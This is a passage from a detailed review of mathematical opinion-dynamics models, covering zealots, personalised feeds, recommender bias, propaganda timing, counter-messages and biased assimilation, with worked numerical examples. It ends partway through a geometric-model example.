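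Under majority rule, stubborn agents need to be far more numerous. Galam and Jacobs (2007), in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, added stubborn agents ("inflexibles") to discussion groups of three. When both sides have the same share of inflexibles, the initial majority keeps its lead if that share is below 25% of the population. With 15% on each side, the population settles at about 82% to 18%. Above 25% on each side, the population ends up evenly split wherever it starts.

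Small differences between the sides matter much more than in the voter model. When Galam and Jacobs set one side's inflexibles at 17% and the other's at 15%, the tipping point for the stronger side fell to 47%. Against an opponent with 15% inflexibles, a lead of about 5.5 points guarantees victory from any starting level of support. If only one side has inflexibles, it needs about 17% of the population to guarantee victory. Winning may still be slow. An opinion that starts with 20% inflexibles and no other supporters takes 15 rounds of discussion to gain a majority. Galam and Jacobs point out that this could mean many months, so an election might well come first.

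However, a population does not always reach agreement when only one side has zealots. *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) examines a voter model in which an opinion's pull is its share of the population raised to a power γ. If γ = 1, this is the ordinary voter model, and any fixed share of zealots on one side leads to consensus. If γ is below 1, small groups have disproportionate influence. At γ = 0.5, for example, an opinion held by 4% of people has 20% of the pull it would have if everyone held it.

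The effect on the outcome is large. Consensus on the zealots' side is stable only if

(1 − z) × f′(0) < 1

where z is the zealots' share and f′(0) is the rate at which an opinion's pull grows when almost nobody holds it. For γ below 1 this rate is infinite, so no number of zealots can make consensus stable in a very large population. Solving the model's equation at γ = 0.5 shows how much dissent survives:

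| Zealots for A | Total support for A | Support for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 41% |
| 30% | 74% | 26% |
| 50% | 85% | 15% |

In a finite population, a large enough fluctuation will eventually produce consensus, since B has no zealots to revive it.

When γ is above 1, small minorities lose influence, and enough zealots can force agreement whatever the starting opinions. At γ = 2 the required share of zealots is about 17%, the same as Galam and Jacobs found, because the model is then equivalent to majority rule in groups of three. Below the required share, a majority for B may last almost indefinitely. At γ = 3 with few zealots, Kitching and colleagues calculate that it would last around 10^50 sweeps with just 100 agents.

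There is little evidence on which case applies to real people. Kitching and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Bibb Latané in which a group's influence grew with its size to the power of roughly 0.24 or 0.46, and research on language change that suggests an exponent of 1.31. Latané measured the effect of group size in particular settings, so applying his exponents to shares of an entire population requires a further assumption. With an exponent below 1, two opinions would coexist even without zealots.

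Fixed personal preferences can also sustain dissent. In another version of the model, half of the flexible agents prefer A and half prefer B, and each agent is more easily persuaded towards the opinion it prefers. If a switch to the preferred opinion succeeds 75% of the time and a switch away from it succeeds 25% of the time, zealots must make up more than 40% of the population to produce consensus.

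### Opposed sources when opinions lie on a scale

All of these models record only which side a person takes. In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Abelson studied agents who hold a position on a continuous scale and move gradually towards the people who influence them. Such agents almost always end in agreement, and Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" to obtain two camps instead. Taylor proposed an answer in 1968 by adding several communication sources with fixed opinions. As set out in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), each agent's opinion xᵢ follows

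dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σₖ bᵢₖ(uₖ − xᵢ)

The first sum is the pull of other agents, where aᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j. The second is the pull of the sources, where uₖ is the position of source k and bᵢₖ is agent i's "persuasibility" by it. If every agent is influenced by at least one source, directly or through other agents, opinions settle at a single equilibrium that does not depend on where they started.

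Suppose two sources stand at 1 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If both influence everyone equally, the whole population moves to 5. In the voter model, the same two sources would keep the population split around 50:50, because each agent must adopt one opinion or the other.

Taylor's model does produce two camps if the sources reach different people. Let one community hear only the source at 9 and the other only the source at 1, with each community also feeling a pull from the other. The gap between them at equilibrium is

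gap = 8b / (b + 2a)

where b is the pull of a community's own source and a is the pull of the other community. If the two pulls are equal, the communities settle at about 6.3 and 3.7, a spread of 0.27. If the pull between communities is only a tenth as strong, they settle at 8.3 and 1.7, with a spread of 0.67. As in Bhat and Redner's two-community network, weaker ties or stronger sources deepen the division, but here the opinions themselves move apart and the gap is permanent. *Destabilizing a Social Network Model via Intrinsic Feedback Vulnerabilities* (2024) adopts Taylor's model partly for this "realistic expression of enduring dissent".

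At equilibrium, if every agent is influenced by a source, nobody is more extreme than the most extreme source, and a single source brings everyone to its position. Opposed sources can also reduce existing polarisation. If half the population starts at 0 and half at 10, two sources at 1 and 9 that reach everyone equally will bring both halves to 5.

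## What happens when each user is shown content fitted to past opinions?

In the models, personalised content speeds up agreement if people rarely follow it and keeps a population divided if they follow it often. It mostly preserves existing differences. A propagandist pushes everyone towards one fixed position, so a feed that repeats people's own views can hinder propaganda as well as help it.

### A source that learns from each user

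De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2022), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, start from the voter model, in which agents copy random peers, and give each agent a private source. The source stands for a ranked feed or a search engine that learns from a user's record. Half the agents, on average, start with opinion A and half with B, and everyone can meet everyone. The program repeats four steps:

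1. It picks an agent at random.
2. With probability λ, the agent adopts the opinion its personal source shows.
3. Otherwise the agent copies a random peer.
4. The program multiplies by c the odds that the source will next show the opinion the agent now holds.

Here λ is the influence strength, and c = 1 + δ sets how fast the source learns. Let n be the number of an agent's updates that ended in A minus the number that ended in B. The source then shows A with probability

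cⁿ / (1 + cⁿ)

With δ = 0.01, a source shows A 50% of the time at first, 73% when n = 100, and 95% when n = 300. The source counts every update, including those in which the agent copied a peer, and never drops old ones from the count.

If c = 1, the source never learns and works like a coin toss, which makes this the voter model with spontaneous switching.

### Why weak personalisation speeds up agreement

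With personal sources, a lead for A tends to grow, which it doesn't in the plain voter model. When A is slightly ahead, more updates end in A, so the average record tilts towards A and the sources show A more often. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that the average record grows in proportion to e^(δt/2), where t counts sweeps. With δ = 0.01, the average record grows by a factor of 2.7 every 200 sweeps.

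The same feedback also makes individuals diverge. Some agents have copied B more often by chance, and their sources push them further towards B. The spread of the records eventually grows in proportion to e^(λδt/2). This growth is slower because an agent's own record affects the agent only when it follows its source. At λ = 0.2, the spread takes 1,000 sweeps to grow by a factor of 2.7.

The outcome depends on whether the average or the spread grows large first. The average grows faster, but it starts lower in a large population because chance leads are proportionally smaller, while the spread starts at the same level regardless of population size. If the average grows large first, almost every source ends up showing the same opinion, and consensus follows quickly. For a million agents with λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formulas give about 1,800 sweeps to reach the point where almost every source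 shows the same opinion. The plain voter model would take about 690,000 sweeps on average to reach consensus.

### Why strong personalisation freezes a division

If the spread wins, some sources show almost nothing but A and others almost nothing but B. Consider an agent whose source always shows B. It can adopt A only by copying a peer, which happens with probability (1 − λ)x when a share x of the population holds A. Its record moves towards A only if this probability is above one half, so A must have a majority of

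x > 1 / (2(1 − λ))

At λ = 0.2, a majority of 62.5% is enough to win over the agents whose sources favour B. At λ = 0.4 the majority must be 83%, and from λ = 0.5 upwards no majority is large enough. De Marzo and colleagues give the required lead of the majority over the minority as λ/(1 − λ). Opinion can stay divided only when the lead is smaller than this, and they suggest looking for this limit in real communities that choose between two options.

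Each agent's leaning becomes fixed, but its opinion can still change. In an evenly divided population, an agent whose source always shows A still holds B after (1 − λ)/2 of its updates, or 30% at λ = 0.4. De Marzo and colleagues call this state polarised because the two groups have lasting preferences, unlike the even split at c = 1, where no agent prefers either side. The model has only two opinions, so it cannot show whether the groups' views are far apart.

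### How large a population can still agree

For λ below 1/2, De Marzo and colleagues find that consensus is assured if the number of agents is below

((1 − λ)² / λ²) × (δ/2) × (1 + λ/δ)^(1/λ)

The limit on the number of agents is calculated by requiring the majority margin to exceed λ/(1 − λ) at the moment when the spread of the records becomes large. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, the limit is 16 × 0.005 × 21⁵, or about 327,000 agents. At λ = 0.4 it is 2.25 × 0.005 × 41^2.5, or about 120. Doubling λ, the influence of personalised content, therefore cuts the limit by a factor of about 2,700.

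A source that learns very fast settles on the first opinion the agent holds. The limit is then (1 − λ)²/λ⁶, which is lower but never zero.

| Influence strength λ | Majority needed to win over the other side | Population limit, slow learning (δ = 0.01) | Population limit, very fast learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 10 billion | 810,000 |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 327,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 2,500 | 670 |
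| 0.4 | 83% | 120 | 88 |

The slow-learning formula rests on several approximations:

- Everyone can meet everyone, and opinions start at random.
- δ is much smaller than both 1 and λ.
- The source's response to an agent's record is a straight line, which is accurate only while records are short.
- The initial chance lead has its typical size, so an unlucky run below the limit may still stay divided.

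The formula also gives only a lower bound on the limit, because in larger populations a growing majority may still win over the few agents whose sources oppose it. At λ = 0.4, the paper's estimate of when the average outgrows the spread gives a limit of about 215 agents, not 120. In 1,000 simulated runs per setting at δ = 0.01, the share of runs that reached consensus fell gradually as the population grew, which agreed reasonably well with a refined version of the bound. The table is therefore a better guide to how steeply the limit falls than to its exact value.

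### Algorithms that favour contact between similar people

A platform can also personalise by choosing whose posts a user sees. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, study this with opinions anywhere from 0 to 1 and a bounded-confidence rule, under which two agents at most ε apart move to the midpoint of their opinions. The algorithm picks an agent's partner with probability proportional to

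(distance between their opinions)^(−γ)

At γ = 0, every partner is equally likely to be picked. At γ = 1.3, someone 0.05 away is about ten times as likely to be picked as someone 0.3 away.

The researchers ran 500 agents 100 times for each setting. Without the algorithm, the population agrees if ε is above roughly 0.3.

| Confidence bound ε | Without the algorithm | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
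| 0.2 | Two clusters | Moves towards three as γ rises |
| 0.32 | One cluster | Begins to split below γ = 1, nearly always two by γ = 1.6 |
| 0.35 | One cluster | Begins to split at about γ = 1.3 |
| above 0.4 | One cluster | One cluster, but much more slowly |

Even where the model eventually reaches agreement, the delay matters because a real population might never get there. At ε = 0.4, convergence time grows roughly as exp(γ^3.4), so it is about 2.7 times as long at γ = 1 as at γ = 0, and 140 times as long at γ = 1.6.

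Sîrbu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm increases polarisation, measured as the average distance in opinion between pairs of agents, compared with the same model without the algorithm. They also prove that no interaction can increase the total distance between agents, so the population always ends up closer together than it began. The algorithm therefore increases polarisation only by limiting how much opinions converge.

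Sîrbu and colleagues found that populations of 100 split more readily than populations of 1,000, probably because small populations have fewer agents in the middle to connect the two sides. Population size has the opposite effect in the voter model with personal sources, so whether large platforms are especially prone to division depends on the model.

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) keeps two opinions but adds a timeline. Each of 100,000 users posts an opinion to friends when active, then looks at up to 20 posts. If 30% of these support opinion A, the user adopts A with probability 0.3. The paper compares four ways to choose the posts: at random, oldest first, newest first, or those matching the user's current opinion first.

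When the population starts evenly divided, all four rules leave the split at about 50–50. When A starts with 20%, only the preference rule changes the split. Many users who hold B no longer see any posts for A, so they cannot switch, and A falls to between 6% and 9% after 500 time steps. A doesn't disappear, even when it starts with 1%, because the rule also shows its remaining supporters posts for A. The preference rule therefore leads to majority dominance, with the population less evenly divided than at the start.

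In clustered networks, where a user's friends are often friends with each other, large patches of like-minded users formed even though overall opinion stayed split 50–50. Such patches barely appeared in random networks and were rarer still where some users had many links. When timelines held only five posts, the random and newest-first rules produced stronger patches in clustered networks than the preference rule did, because the preference rule helps a lone dissenter keep finding the few posts that agree with them. Starnini and colleagues describe a related result by Santos and others, in which suggesting new contacts based on shared friends can foster polarisation even if the platform ignores users' opinions.

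### Three routes to two camps

These models change several things at once, so it is hard to tell what causes the division. Michaud and Jansson (2026), in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, separate the possible causes in one set of equations. They track the average opinions of two groups on a scale from −1 to +1, with 0 as neutral, and ask when the groups settle at opposite positions.

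| Route | What happens | When a two-camp state first exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural | People give more weight to messages that fit their current view | filtering strength k = 2 |
| Structural | Each group hears more from its own members | β × η = 1 |
| Mediated | An intermediary adapts each message to its receiver | β × τ = 1 |

η is the share of the difference between the groups that survives when their messages mix, and τ is how far the intermediary replaces the common message with the receiver's own position. β is how much the channel amplifies a signal, so a mild signal arrives stronger when β is above 1.

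The mediated route is the closest to personalised content. Suppose both groups draw on the same pool of messages, and they stand at p and −p. The pool averages out to 0, so the only thing that distinguishes what they receive is the tailoring, and the groups come to rest where

p = tanh(βτp)

The tanh function keeps opinions within the scale. This equation has a solution other than p = 0 only if βτ is above 1. Since τ cannot exceed 1, tailoring can produce two camps only if β is above 1, meaning that the feed returns people's views to them stronger than they were.

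Even then, the two camps may not last. At β = 2, a two-camp state exists from τ = 0.5 but is unstable until τ reaches about 0.62. Below that, if both groups lean slightly in the same direction, they move together to a consensus at about 0.96, near the end of the scale. Above 0.62, the camps can persist at positions of at least 0.71 on either side of neutral. Consensus is also stable there, so starting opinions determine which occurs. Unlike the averaging model of Sîrbu and colleagues, this model can turn a small initial difference into a large one.

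Michaud and Jansson are particularly interested in generative AI, which can rewrite messages as well as rank them. A tool that makes every sender's post more forceful cannot separate the groups by itself, because both still read the same mixture, but it can make existing segregation more harmful. With β = 1.8, a two-camp state requires segregation η of about 0.56. If the tool gives 70% weight to a version that doubles mild positions, the required η falls to about 0.33. With a tool that adapts messages to each reader, a two-camp state can exist without segregation.

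Individual filtering and tailoring can also combine to produce two camps when each is at half the level it would need alone. The groups' positions would not then reveal how much each had contributed. The paper uses no data and treats each group as a single average with no internal disagreement. It is useful for showing which causes are sufficient in principle. According to the paper, personalised messages do not consistently outperform generic ones in experiments.

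### Reinforcement is different from propaganda

The personalised sources described so far have no political aim. If a user's opinion moves from A to B, the source's content changes to match, whereas a propagandist's message stays the same whatever the user believes. Public debate often treats the two as the same because a propagandist can use a platform's recommender to deliver messages, but their effects on opinion differ.

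In a separate set of runs of their model, Perra and Rocha replaced 10% of the posts shown to every user with posts for A. Under all four sorting rules, A grew from 20% of users to a majority within about 150 time steps, and nearly everyone held it by step 500. The filter no longer protected B's supporters from A, because one planted post in a timeline of 20 gives a B supporter a 5% chance of switching to A at each visit. When only one post in 20 was planted, the preference rule slowed the spread of A, especially in clustered networks, where B lasted longer in patches of like-minded users. With about three or more planted posts in 20, the sorting rule made little difference, except that A still spread most slowly when the oldest posts were shown first.

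Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments*, which adds fixed media sources to the model with opinions from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.5, an extremist source at 0 eventually draws all the agents to its position. When agents are less open-minded, a stronger recommender leaves more of them outside the source's cluster, but opinions also fragment more. They conclude that recommenders appear to help a population avoid complete manipulation.

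The voter model with personal sources gives a figure for this protection, although De Marzo and colleagues did not include a propagandist. Suppose half the personal sources have settled on each opinion, and a propagandist who always sends A now decides a share q of all updates, in place of copying from peers. In a large population, the agents whose sources show B start to change their leaning only if

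q > λ² / (1 − λ)

The propagandist must decide 5% of updates at λ = 0.2 and 27% at λ = 0.4. From λ = 0.5 upwards, the required share is impossible to reach because it is larger than the share the personal sources leave free. In the plain voter model, any q above 0 eventually converts everyone.

The same calculation shows what happens if the propagandist uses the recommender to choose an audience. In the table, λ = 0.4 and the number of messages is fixed at a tenth of all updates.

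| Who receives the messages for A | Overall support for A | Support among those whose sources show A | Support among those whose sources show B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Everyone | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Only those whose sources show A | 60% | 84% | 36% |
| Only those whose sources show B | 60% | 76% | 44% |

Overall support is the same in the last three rows because each message replaces one act of copying a random peer, and so adds the same amount of support whoever receives it. But the gap between the groups widens from 40 to 48 points if the recommender sends the propaganda to people who already agree, and narrows to 32 if it sends it to those who don't. An algorithm that predicts engagement might well favour people who already agree, so a propagandist may divide a population further without intending to.

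Some platforms also sell or grant greater visibility. *Echo chamber formation sharpened by priority users* (Ferraz de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno, 2024) simulates 10,000 users on a follower network. The recommender normally decides whether a post reaches a follower by comparing the two users' opinions, but posts by priority users reach all their followers. People who receive a post shift their opinion towards or away from it, and are more likely to shift away the further it is from their own opinion.

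Boosting ordinary users reduced echo chambers, presumably because their posts got past the filter. The effect of boosting stubborn users, who never change their opinion, depended on the position they held. In a population that would otherwise reach consensus, stubborn extremists produced echo chambers in about half of the runs once they made up 2.4% of users, or 1.9% if the platform boosted them. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues instead boosted stubborn users at the exact centre of the scale, a polarised population moved rapidly towards consensus.

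A campaign can also choose its audience by how weakly people hold their views. Gündüç (2021), in *The Effect of Social Media on Shaping Individuals Opinion Formation*, models a 200-step campaign among 40,000 voters, initially split evenly between two parties. Each voter has a position on three issues, such as the economy, health and security, and the sign of their sum decides the vote. Voters discuss one issue at a time and move closer if they differ by at most 1.216, on a scale where the two parties' supporters average −1 and +1. The parties send messages only to voters whose position on an issue is within 0.3 of neutral. An accepted message shifts that position by up to 0.5. For instance, a voter at −0.10, 0.05 and −0.05 votes for the negative side, but one message that shifts a position by +0.25 changes the vote.

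Gündüç compares four campaigns, averaging each over 500 starting populations:

- Without messages, support stays close to 50–50 on average, although individual runs end with different winners.
- If one party sends messages, the average shifts in its favour.
- If both send equally persuasive messages, the result is as unpredictable as with none.
- If both send messages but voters always accept one party's and accept the other's half the time, the more persuasive party gains a smaller advantage than it would by campaigning alone.

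The paper argues that shifts of 1% to 2% can decide a close vote and points to the Brexit referendum, which ended 51.9% to 48.1%. But Gündüç's electorate does not polarise. Discussion draws most voters towards the middle within about 60 steps, leaving a few extremists on each side. The messages then tilt this moderate group towards one party, which changes who wins.

The simulations also do not show how much the targeting contributes, because every message goes to weakly committed voters and no run sends the same number of messages to randomly chosen voters.

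## Can a single fixed message split a population?

A single fixed message can split a population if people ignore or reject views far from their own. If people ignore distant views, the message attracts only those already near it, and a stronger message may attract fewer people. If people move away from messages they disagree with, repeating one message can drive a population to opposite extremes, even if the sender only wants to win supporters.

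### How a fixed message leaves people behind

Pineda and Buendía (2014), in *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, compare the two standard versions of bounded confidence, both with opinions from 0 to 1 and a confidence bound ε. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, two agents meet at random and, if they are less than ε apart, move towards each other:

xᵢ → xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ) and xⱼ → xⱼ + μ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

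With the usual choice of μ = 0.5, both end up at the midpoint. In the Hegselmann–Krause rule, an agent takes in everyone at once and adopts the average of all opinions within ε of its own, including its own:

xᵢ → average of all xⱼ with |xⱼ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

The Deffuant–Weisbuch rule resembles a conversation between two people, and the Hegselmann–Krause rule resembles discussion in a large group. If opinions start evenly spread and there is no source, the population reaches consensus when ε is above roughly 0.27 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second. Below these thresholds, it splits into about 1/(2ε) clusters that are too far apart to influence one another.

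The same limit applies to a source, so an agent heeds it only if its opinion is within ε of the agent's own. Suppose five agents start at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule with ε = 0.32. Without a source, they all reach 0.5 in four rounds. A source fixed at 1 would count as one extra opinion in the average of any agent within ε of it.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
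|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Final | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Agents 4 and 5 hear the source from the start. Agents 3 and 4 begin 0.2 apart. After round 2 they are 0.34 apart, just over the limit for influencing each other, and the two groups lose contact for good. Agents 3 and 4 finish 0.63 apart. The spread of the whole group rises only from 0.57 to 0.62, but without the source it would have fallen to 0, so the source's main effect is to prevent agreement.

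Timing also matters. If the source had stayed silent for the first four rounds, all five agents would have been at 0.5, too far from its message to be influenced by it.

### Why more propaganda can win fewer people

*How to make an efficient propaganda* (Carletti, Fanelli and colleagues, 2006) studies this timing problem with agents who meet in pairs under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule. After every T meetings, the whole population hears the same message, and agents whose opinions are within ε of it move halfway towards it. The paper finds four regimes, depending on ε and on how extreme the message is. For a message at 0.1, they are as follows.

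| Confidence bound ε | Effect of the message |
|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Everyone adopts it, however often it comes |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | Everyone adopts it if the gaps between messages are long enough |
| 0.28 to 0.4 | Everyone adopts it only if the gaps are neither too short nor too long |
| Below 0.28 | Only people near it adopt it, and its frequency makes no difference |

The researchers illustrate the third regime with 200 agents and ε = 0.4. When T was 1,150, and each agent had about 11 conversations between messages, everyone adopted the message. When T was 200, or about two conversations each, agents near the message converged on it quickly. Those at the far end then drew some moderates into an opposing cluster at about 0.7. When T was 2,700, or 27 conversations each, too many agents had already settled in the middle, leaving one cluster at 0.1 and another close to 0.5.

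Frequent propaganda split into two camps a population that would otherwise have agreed near the centre. The opposition forms because the message removes the moderates who would have brought the far end towards the centre, even though nobody in the model dislikes the message. Carletti and colleagues compare this with the over-exposure of public figures, but offer no data for the comparison. They also assume that opinions start evenly spread, which they consider reasonable for new issues.

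A source can also be too strong. If agents heard only the source and never one another, a source at 1 would win exactly a share ε of an evenly spread population, because nobody else would ever come within reach. Conversation brings the others closer, but only while the source's followers are still near enough for others to heed them. The five agents show this if ε is 0.42:

- A source that counts as one voice wins all five. Its pull on agents 4 and 5 is weak enough that they first drift towards the others, and by the fifth round they have drawn the other three up to within its reach.
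- A source that counts as 20 voices wins two. Agent 4 jumps to 0.93 in the first round, too far for agent 3 to follow, and the other three settle at 0.4.

Pineda and Buendía found the same effect in simulations of 1,000 agents, half of them more open-minded than the other half. The source held a fixed opinion of 1, and each agent consulted it with probability m. The researchers counted how many of 100 runs ended with the source winning over more than half the population. When the two halves had confidence bounds of around 0.45 and 0.25, a source with m = 0.6 won a majority less often than one with m = 0.1. When both bounds were small, agents moved towards the message slowly enough to influence others on the way, and a source with a higher m won more followers. The source generally did best when the two halves differed clearly in open-mindedness.

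Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, a source with m = 0.6 rarely won a majority. The source's weight can also represent a group of radicals who all voice the same opinion, so adding radicals to a population may leave fewer people radicalised.

### The same effect in a model of culture

A similar result appears in a model without an opinion scale. The political scientist Robert Axelrod described each person by a list of cultural features, such as language or social norms, each with several options. Two neighbours interact with a probability equal to the share of features they have in common, and one then copies a feature from the other. People with nothing in common never interact, so this rule limits who can influence whom, as ε does.

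In *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci added a fixed message to a 50-by-50 grid of agents, each with ten features and 35 options per feature. An agent interacted with the message with probability B and otherwise with a neighbour.

| Intensity B | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | One shared culture, which could be any of the possible ones |
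| 0.005 | One shared culture, identical to the message |
| Above about 0.05 | Many separate cultures, more of them as B rises |

Above the threshold, some areas still adopted the message, but they were smaller at higher intensities. The researchers' explanation, which matches the one for bounded confidence, is that an intense message quickly converts those who share something with it, and the converts then have too little in common with their neighbours to spread it.

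Here the population fragments into many cultures, not two distant camps. This result also depends on the assumption that people who share nothing with a message ignore it. *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift* drops this assumption and adds random changes to people's features, and finds that a message that can affect anyone makes the culture more uniform. Even under the original rule, a message of almost no intensity may produce a single culture in settings where the population would otherwise stay divided, according to *Revisiting the effect of external fields in Axelrod's model of social dynamics* (2012).

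### Fixed and shifting messages

If a fixed message fails because it is too far from most people's opinions, a sender might do better by changing the message over time. In *Optimal Opinion Control*, Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2015) let one strategic agent state a different opinion in each period, whatever it really believed, to bring as many others as possible within a chosen range of opinions by the end. The best sequence was extremely hard to find even with a handful of other agents and ten periods, and searches that relied on random trials found almost no good ones. It is therefore implausible that a sender could solve this problem exactly for a real platform, but simpler approaches still outperform a fixed message in simulations.

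*Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks* (Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and shifting messages on artificial networks of 1,000 people. Each person had 20 links on average, mostly within communities of 20 to 50, and followed the Hegselmann–Krause rule with a personal ε between 0.05 and 0.25. Between one and 20 stubborn agents promoted an opinion of 1. Some held it throughout, while others started at the centre and moved to 1 during the run.

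| Message | Final opinions |
|---|---|
| None | Usually two or three main clusters, average about 0.5 |
| Fixed at 1 | One group near 1 and one near 0, average up to about 0.7 |
| Shifting from 0.5 to 1 | At least 85% of people near 1, even with a single stubborn agent |

The fixed message attracted about 30% of the population within the first few steps. It hardly changed the distribution of opinions far from 1, and adding more than ten stubborn agents barely increased its reach. The population would have been divided anyway, so the message contributed to polarisation by moving one side to the extreme. The shifting message moved almost everyone to the extreme, which left the population much less divided. A sender promoting an extreme opinion might therefore polarise people more by persuading some of them than by persuading nearly all of them.

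The shifting message was slower, and adding stubborn agents didn't always help. When many of them were well connected, much of the population settled at 0.5 early and lost contact with agents whose opinions were further away.

Chen and Zaman (2025), in *Optimizing Influence Campaigns*, tested messages that adapt to their audience on networks taken from Twitter. They report that such messages shift average opinion more than approaches that ignore bounded confidence, and can raise or lower polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, depending largely on the sender's aim. In a small test, ten users in a line had opinions evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.1. Opinions gathered around 0.55 when three accounts aimed to lower the variance, and the two ends moved further apart when the accounts aimed to raise it.

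Both studies assume that people respond only to how close a message is to their own view. Nobody in these models notices when an account's opinions drift, and nobody unfollows it. The models also leave out rival senders, who may answer an extreme message.

### Can a counter-message prevent the split?

In *How does propaganda influence the opinion dynamics of a population?*, Timothy (2017) simulated extremist propaganda and then added a counter-message. At each step, each of 25,000 agents saw the opinion of one random user and moved towards it if it was within ε of their own. They responded in the same way to a message at 1, which could influence only agents already at 0.9 or above.

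When people were not very open-minded (ε up to 0.1), extremists stayed at about 10% of the population, the share that the message could reach directly. Their share rose to about 20% as ε increased. Near ε = 0.25 the outcome became unpredictable. Extremists disappeared in some runs and made up about half the population in another, although the runs differed only in their random starting opinions and encounters. Above 0.275, all but a few extremists agreed. Chance may therefore matter more than the propaganda in the range where the population is most sensitive.

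Timothy then added a second source that could also influence only people within 0.1 of its position. At ε = 0.25, a counter-message at about 0.2 or 0.8 eliminated extremism, whereas one at the exact centre increased it. A counter-message at 0.8 probably works because it gathers a group close enough to the extremists to draw them back, whereas a group at 0.5 is too far away. This does not explain why a message at 0.2 also works.

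A counter-message can also increase extremism if it is too close to the extreme. Even when users did not influence one another, a counter-message just above 0.9 raised the extremist share from 10% to about 20%, apparently by moving people from just above 0.8 into the range of the extremist message.

Timothy concludes that the best counter-message is not necessarily centrist. The exact positions are less certain, because they come from a few random runs in the range where outcomes were already unstable. Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, also found abrupt changes when two stubborn groups competed under the Hegselmann–Krause rule. A small change in a parameter could move all the ordinary agents from one group to the other. In many cases the most successful group was medium-sized and held a position between the centre and the extremes.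 The stubborn groups often moderated the population instead of polarising it.

### When people push one another away

Repulsion would seem to make division more likely than bounded confidence does, but this depends on who repels whom.

Vaz Martins, Pineda and Toral (2010), in *Mass media and repulsive interactions in continuous-opinion dynamics*, made a random share of the links between agents repulsive. Two agents with such a link moved apart when they met if their opinions were within ε of each other. All agents within ε of a regular outside message still moved towards it. With ε = 0.1 and no repulsive links, the population broke into separate clusters, and the message attracted only the agents near it. Once about 30% of links were repulsive, the message could attract almost everyone.

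This happens because repulsion keeps clusters from becoming fixed. Agents keep drifting out of their groups and eventually come within reach of the message. Those that reach the message's exact position stop moving, since repulsion has no gap to widen between two agents with identical opinions. When the message was rare and there were many repulsive links, agents scattered faster than it could gather them. Among very open-minded agents (ε = 0.7) with many repulsive links, an extreme message gathered most of the population, and the few remaining agents formed a cluster at the opposite extreme.

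In this model, people repel one another, but the message does not repel them. A fixed message divides people more directly if their reaction to it depends on whether they already agree. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, meaning that people readily accept evidence for their own view and discount evidence against it.

*Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) gives a rule for this. A person at x, between 0 and 1, multiplies the evidence for 1 by xᵇ and the evidence for 0 by (1 − x)ᵇ, where b is the strength of the bias. If a share s of what the person sees favours 1, the two pulls balance where

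(x / (1 − x))^(b − 1) = (1 − s) / s

Suppose 70% of what everyone sees favours 1. With a strong bias of b = 2, there is an unstable balance point at 0.3, so someone who starts at 0.35 ends at 1 and someone who starts at 0.25 ends at 0, although both have seen the same material. With a weaker bias of b = 0.5, both move to about 0.84. Whether the same one-sided coverage divides people therefore depends on how strong their bias is.

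### How an advertiser can polarise by accident

Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, extend biased assimilation to several topics at once. A person's opinions form a list of numbers u, one for each topic, positive for support and negative for opposition. The squares of the numbers add up to 1, so everyone has the same total amount of concern to divide among topics. A message v has the same form. To find how far a person agrees with it, multiply the two numbers for each topic and add up the results, which gives a value ⟨u, v⟩ between −1 and 1. The person's new opinion is

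u + η⟨u, v⟩v

rescaled so that the squares again add up to 1. Here η is the influence strength. If agreement is positive, the person moves towards the message. If it is negative, they move towards the opposite of the message.

Repeating one message splits this population quickly. With η = 1, each repetition doubles the part of a person's opinion that lies along the message, relative to the rest. Two people whose agreement with the message starts at 0.17 and −0.17 reach 0.98 and −0.98 after five repetitions. In a large population with evenly spread opinions, about half end up on each side, whatever the message.

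The sender need not want to split the population. Suppose an advertiser is selling an electric car that nobody has an opinion about yet. Anna cares only about climate action, so her opinions on climate action, tax cuts and the car are (1, 0, 0). Ben mildly opposes climate action and strongly supports tax cuts, so his are (−0.5, 0.87, 0). Their agreement is −0.5.

The ad that wins the most support from Anna links the car to climate action, with v = (0.58, 0, 0.82). It affects the two of them as follows:

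1. Anna's agreement with the ad is 0.58. Adding 0.58 times the ad to her opinions gives (1.33, 0, 0.47), which rescales to (0.94, 0, 0.33). She now likes the car.
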